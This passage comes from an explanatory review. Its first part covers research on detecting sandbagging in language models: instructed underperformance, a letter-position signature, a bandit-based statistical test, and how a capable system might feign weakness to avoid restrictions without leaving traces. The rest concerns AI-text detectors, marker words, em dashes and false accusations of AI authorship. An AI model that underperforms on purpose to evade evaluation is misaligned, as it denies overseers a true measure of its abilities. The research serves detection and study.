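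A weak model also has few right answers to avoid. If Llama either knew an answer or guessed, its normal accuracy of 26.4 percent in law would mean that it knew about 18 percent of the answers. Avoiding all of those would still leave an accuracy of about 8 percent, too close to chance for Cacioli's strict threshold. But this can't explain the results in psychology, where Llama's accuracy fell only from 57.6 to 41.8 percent. Qwen and Phi were able to avoid right answers, although a general instruction to do badly did not lead them to do so. When Cacioli asked for the least likely answer instead, Qwen's accuracy in economics fell to 2.4 percent and Phi's to 3.0 percent.

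### How useful the position signature is

Cacioli proposes low entropy as a sign of sandbagging, since an evaluator can calculate it from the answers alone. The evidence for Llama's preference for the letters E, F and G is strong across its answers as a whole but weaker for individual questions. Cacioli had decided in advance that at least half of the answers should keep the same letter after rotation, but only 37.3 percent did. Many of the others moved to another of the three favored letters.

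Only one model produced the signature, and its strength varied between the two studies even though they used the same questions. Phi favored J in the first study but not in the second. The rate of false alarms is also unknown. Language models can fall back on favorite positions when they are unsure, so an honest model might look like a sandbagger when the questions are too hard for it. An evaluator could check for this by giving the model equally hard questions on a harmless subject.

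### A test based on strategic scores

The methods described so far look for traces that an underperforming system leaves unintentionally. In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) instead calculate how a system with a reason to underperform would behave, and check whether a series of scores fits that behavior. They use a "bandit" model, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with random payoffs.

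The agent faces 50 tasks that measure dangerous abilities and can respond to each in five ways. The most dangerous response earns 78.4 points on average and the least dangerous 2.4. The agent aims to earn points, but the evaluators withdraw it if its total reaches a safety limit. If it stays below the limit, it can then collect points freely in further rounds. Its best strategy is therefore often to sandbag by choosing less dangerous responses than it could.

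The test compares how probable the observed scores are under this sandbagging strategy and under honest incompetence, which Dyer and colleagues represent as always giving the least dangerous response. The null hypothesis is that the system is sandbagging, and the test rejects it only if the scores are sufficiently improbable under it. An inconclusive result therefore leaves the system under suspicion, whereas an ordinary capability test would leave it looking harmless.

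In simulations with a lenient limit of 500 points, the test separated the two kinds of agent almost perfectly. A strategic agent could give several dangerous responses before it had to hold back, while an incompetent one rarely gave any. With a strict limit of 100 points, which allows only one extremely dangerous response, the test was almost useless when the agent expected 100 rounds of freedom. The strategic agent then had to give the least dangerous response nearly all the time, just as the incompetent one did. The test already uses the likelihood ratio, so it failed because the scores contained almost no evidence, not because of a template mismatch.

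The test also requires the evaluator to know what the agent wants, what limit it believes applies, and how an incompetent agent would behave. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced system might anticipate the test and underperform in another way. They ran the test only on simulated agents, so its accuracy with language models is unknown.

### From instructed to unprompted sandbagging

The small models underperformed because Cacioli told them to, without giving a reason or a method. A frontier system (one of the most capable of its time) that underperformed without being told to would presumably have a reason, such as avoiding restrictions. It might need to fail only on the dangerous subjects and could choose believable wrong answers. As Cacioli notes, such a system would not leave the position signature, so a normal spread of answer letters would not show that it had tried its best.

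The absence of below-chance scores also does not show whether a symptom validity test would catch larger models. A more capable system might take an instruction to underperform to mean that it should avoid right answers, and the test could then detect its below-chance score. But a system trying to pass as weak has good reason to stay near chance, as about half of the human feigners did. Some tests of probes also found a gap between instructed and unprompted lies, which is another reason for caution.

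The test format also limits the conclusions. Cacioli's models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, but many capability tests now consist of long tasks, such as writing software, that have no chance level to fall below. Researchers can create more realistic cases by training password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. The evaluator then knows that the model has the ability, but the researchers have still decided how the model will hide it.

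## Suspicion and false accusation in everyday writing

A teacher, client or website editor who suspects that a text came from an AI system usually never learns who wrote it, whereas a researcher who tells a model to underperform knows which of its failures are faked.

Wikipedia editors can put a banner on any page that they think contains AI-generated text. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,882 of these banners from the English edition, dating from October 2024 to September 2026. Nobody knows how many of the banners were correct or how many machine-written pages have none, so the data cannot be used to calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. Three editors placed about 70 percent of the banners, so a higher total could mean that there was more AI text or just that those editors were more active.

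Press reports of false accusations have a similar problem because they come from people who protested. Some of these people may be lying, and others who were falsely accused may have kept quiet. The firmest evidence comes from texts written before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, because nearly any flag on them is a false alarm. But these texts only show how a detector treats human writing from several years ago, and people's writing has changed since then.

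### Writers who fit the template

Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years of experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client, hoping to develop a book proposal. The client replied that several detectors had flagged it as machine-generated. McGraw told Johnston that she had written all of it herself and believes she did not get the job because of the flags. The client confirmed screening the sample but said the decision was based on experience and fit, and an outsider cannot verify either account.

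The science blogger Janelle Shane has a stronger case because the flagged passage came from her 2019 book. In late 2022, a detector reported 98.7 percent confidence that the passage was machine-generated. Johnston suggests that the book may have looked highly typical because it was in a language model's training data. That explanation would not apply to an unpublished sample like McGraw's. A result from a 2022 detector is also weak evidence about current detectors.

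Readers also make accusations without using a detector. Drucker (2026), in *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?*, reports that social media users accused Nike of using AI in May 2026 because of a dash in a post about the tennis player Jannik Sinner. The post also said that Sinner's record "isn't just history", a phrasing many readers associate with AI, so the dash may not have been the only reason.

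Readers in different settings find different things suspicious. Morgenstern and colleagues also surveyed 74 high school and university students in Vermont. Over 90 percent thought they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written something. Some named mistakes as a sign of AI, while others named the absence of mistakes. One described AI writing as having both extremely formal grammar and many grammatical errors. Most agreed that AI writing was neutral and unemotional, whereas Wikipedia editors complained that it was promotional and too enthusiastic.

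Morgenstern and colleagues argue that students and encyclopedia editors both react to writing that seems wrong for its setting. Students expect conversation to be personal, and editors expect articles to be neutral. Their cues contradict each other, but both can still be useful because a cue's validity depends on how people normally write in that setting. However, people who break the local conventions risk being falsely accused, such as someone who texts in formal prose or a newcomer to Wikipedia who gushes about a favorite band. Autistic people may also be at risk, though the existing evidence that readers and detectors mistake their writing for AI is anecdotal, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

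Sometimes an accusation of using AI is a complaint about indifference rather than authorship. The survey included a short exchange in which one person answers another's opinion with "this feels very chatgpt". Some students took this as a rebuke for not caring about the conversation, and proving who wrote the message would not address that complaint.

### Non-native English writers

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays as AI-generated but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders, as *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts. The misclassified essays were unusually predictable. More of the American essays were flagged after the researchers had ChatGPT simplify their vocabulary. Fewer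 of the TOEFL essays were flagged after ChatGPT enriched theirs, so an honest student could have looked more human to the detectors by using AI.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) complicates this result with a larger test. It ran 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, before and after professional editing by native speakers. These are the false-alarm rates of seven of the detectors on documents from 2018 to 2022.

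| Detector | Original manuscripts | Edited manuscripts |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

If non-native English were triggering the detectors, editing should have reduced false alarms for all of them. It roughly halved MAGE's false alarms but increased Fast-DetectGPT's. Elsewhere, the paper gives somewhat different sizes for these changes, but in the same directions. Log-rank flagged every manuscript both before and after editing, which suggests that its threshold was useless for academic prose, whoever wrote it.

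The test had no manuscripts by native speakers, so it cannot measure a gap between native and non-native speakers. It also had no AI text, so a rate near zero could mean that a detector is good or that it hardly flags anything. One of the three researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company whose records they used.

Park and colleagues did not test commercial detectors, for which the evidence is more reassuring but less direct. Turnitin reported that the detector it sells to schools falsely flagged non-native writers significantly more often than native writers only in texts under 300 words, the company's recommended minimum. Isley and colleagues also measured low false-alarm rates on old admissions essays, which limits how large the gap between groups could be. GPTZero confidently flagged at most 0.3 percent of the essays, so even if one tenth of applicants had written all the flagged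 essays, that group's rate would have been at most 3 percent, far below the 2023 rates.

### Writing to avoid suspicion

McGraw now avoids em dashes and certain words and constructions. She also leaves out an occasional comma, hoping the inconsistency will look human. In Government Technology's *I Dumbed Down My Essay to Avoid Appearance of AI*, a student in New York State recalls quickly swapping in "less intelligent synonyms" after an original paper scored 38 percent AI. Jacobs reports in *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans* that some students even use AI defensively, to avoid being flagged.

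Surveys suggest worry about false accusation is common. In a YouGov poll commissioned by a student support company, three-quarters of UK students who use AI said they felt stressed about being wrongly flagged, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026). *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts, found that students discussed detectors more often than teachers did (31.9 versus 20.4 percent) and often feared future accusations without having faced one. Neither source measured how many students had changed their writing.

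*Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026) describes an experiment in which chains of up to five people took turns editing a news article to make it seem more human. The instructions described an AI system that had already learned from the previous person's edits. No chain ran out of ideas, but the vocabulary became steadily less varied. Errors increased only slightly, and only in the early rounds, although Mezeklieva cites reports of writers, including students, adding mistakes on purpose. The participants judged their own success, so the experiment does not show whether their edits would have convinced anyone else.

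In the other experiment, *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), all participants could use the same chatbot, but the researchers warned only some of them that detection software would scan their text. The two groups' writing did not differ on any stylistic feature the researchers tested. A general warning may have less effect than a personal accusation like McGraw's.

### How a publicized word loses its value

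The best-documented example is "delve". Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked word frequency in the abstracts of about 1.3 million scientific preprints from 2018 to 2024. "Delve" and "intricate" became much more common after ChatGPT's release but began to decline in April 2024, just after researchers had publicly linked such words to AI. The frequency of "significant", which AI also favors but which drew less attention, kept increasing.

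Geng and Trotta conclude that authors were still using AI but removing the notorious words. Use of those words began to decline before GPT-4o came out in May 2024, although other researchers had attributed the decline to that model.

Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analyzed the full text of 14,262 papers presented at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, and reached the opposite conclusion. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore", another publicized word, rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23 over the same years. Because only some of the publicized words declined, Kosch and colleagues think newer models stopped producing those words.

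That argument is not decisive, because authors may have avoided only the most famous words, and figures for a yearly conference are too coarse to show which change came first. Both explanations are probably partly right. The timing of the first decline suggests that authors caused it, but in a July 2026 comparison, The Economist found that the models themselves no longer use "delve". Either way, a reader who still looks for "delve" will miss most current AI text.

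Marker words for AI writing were never strong evidence about a single author. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) reports that the share of abstracts with at least one listed marker word rose from 33.0 percent before ChatGPT to 54.4 percent afterward. That is a large increase for a whole field, but anyone who treated a single marker word as proof of AI use would have wrongly flagged a third of the older abstracts.

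### Dashes and differences between models

The em dash became at least as notorious as "delve" but did not disappear from scientific writing. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, examined the Discussion sections of 69,632 medical preprints. About 4 percent contained an em dash through 2023, 8.0 percent in 2024, 20.3 percent in 2025, and 20.9 percent in early 2026. Acknowledgments and data statements, which authors have little reason to polish with AI, showed almost no increase. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) also reports a rise in US legislators' press releases.

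Assuming human habits had stayed the same, about four-fifths of the 2025 preprints with an em dash would not have had one without AI. Czuma warns that one cannot tell from these figures whether AI helped to write any particular paper. Many authors may have left the dashes in because they had no reason to hide their use of AI.

Em dashes are also stronger evidence of machine writing for some models than for others. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 1.3 from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and none from Meta's Llama models. Several models used them at rates within or near the range of the human essays in the comparison.

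Developers can change these habits quickly. On November 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would obey users who told it not to use em dashes, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters*. The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (2026) reports that by July 2026 ChatGPT used far fewer em dashes than human journalists.

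For that comparison, the magazine had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok write their own versions of its articles from summaries. The human and AI texts totaled 1.2 million words. Only Claude used more em dashes than the human writers. ChatGPT and Claude used "not X but Y" phrasing and groups of three ideas the most, while Gemini and Claude used especially many long, abstract words. All the models used fewer commas and semicolons than people did. The magazine checked its results against American newspapers and popular novels, but a comparison with writing by students or office workers might have given different results.

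By these figures, a professional journalist is now more likely than ChatGPT to use a dash, so for a reader deciding between the two, a dash is evidence of the journalist, not ChatGPT. McGraw's precautions may also be working against her, because dropping dashes and commas makes her punctuation more like ChatGPT's, although this might not affect a detector that weighs the whole text.

### The feedback loop

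Invented numbers can illustrate how publicity affects a cue such as the em dash. Suppose 200 of 1,000 texts are machine-written, and em dashes appear in 60 percent of those and 10 percent of the human-written ones. A reader who flags every text with an em dash catches 120 machine-written texts and wrongly flags 80 human-written ones, so 60 percent of the flags are correct.

Once the cue becomes famous, people who want to hide their use of AI delete the dashes, and developers train their models to use fewer, until only 15 percent of machine-written texts contain one. Some people who write without AI also give up dashes for fear of being accused, which lowers the share of human texts with dashes to 8 percent. The same reader now catches 30 machine-written texts and wrongly flags 64 human ones, so only 32 percent of the flags are correct. The hit rate has fallen by three-quarters, but the false-alarm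 rate has fallen by only one-fifth. The people still under suspicion are mostly careful writers who kept using dashes out of habit or because they never heard that dashes had become suspicious.

The medical preprints show that this decline is not automatic, since a cue stays useful as long as most AI users don't bother to remove it. Cues can also become more common in human writing. Mezeklieva describes research on podcasts and academic talks in which words that ChatGPT favors became more common in speech, apparently because people had picked them up. A writer who adopts such habits will look more suspicious without ever having used AI.

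It is less certain that human writing is becoming more uniform overall. *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?*, from the University of Western Australia, describes a study that linked the spread of language models to less variation in style across more than 880,000 texts. But vocabulary in the CHI papers became more varied, and the shift toward longer words began around 2021, before ChatGPT.

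Publishing a list of cues also narrows what monitors look for. Wikipedia editors maintain a page called "Signs of AI writing", and 66 of the people who placed banners had also edited it. Morgenstern and colleagues measured how the number of different words, V, in editors' stated reasons grew with the total number of words, N, using a formula known as Heaps' law:

V = K × N^β.

K is a constant, and a higher β means new words appear at a faster rate. β was 0.44 for reasons that cited the page and 0.60 for the others, so doubling the text added about 36 percent more distinct words for the reasons that cited the page and 52 percent for the others. A shared list makes editors more consistent, but it also gives them the same blind spots when models change.

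### What a flag can justify

The best current detectors raised very few false alarms on old human writing in the tests on admissions essays and forum posts, but schools check the same people repeatedly. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, an honest student who submitted 100 assignments would have nearly a 10 percent chance of being flagged at least once if false alarms were random. They probably aren't random, and a student whose style fits the template could be flagged several times.

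Turnitin warns that its result should not be the "sole basis for adverse actions against a student", according to NPR (2025). A Florida school district that uses the tool treats its results as a way to start a conversation, not as a basis for grades. An academic told Times Higher Education in *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* that most institutional guidelines specify that a score alone does not prove misconduct.

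One reason for this caution is that the accused cannot examine the evidence. A plagiarism checker can show the passage that a student copied, but a detector typically gives only a verdict and a score. Accusations from human monitors may be becoming just as hard to dispute. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of Wikipedia editors' stated reasons that named a feature of the text fell from about 80 percent to under 20 percent. Many editors now just link to a noticeboard where others have discussed AI-generated pages. The three most active editors started doing this, and others followed about two months later. The link may lead to a good explanation, but by itself it gives the author nothing specific to dispute.

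A magazine editor needs less evidence than a disciplinary panel, because editors decline most stories anyway and don't have to give a reason. Neil Clarke of Clarkesworld told Johnston that detectors could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings, though he does not screen manuscripts with them himself. He also said that suspect submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". This protects a writer's reputation if the suspicion is wrong, but the writer and the editor may never learn of the mistake.
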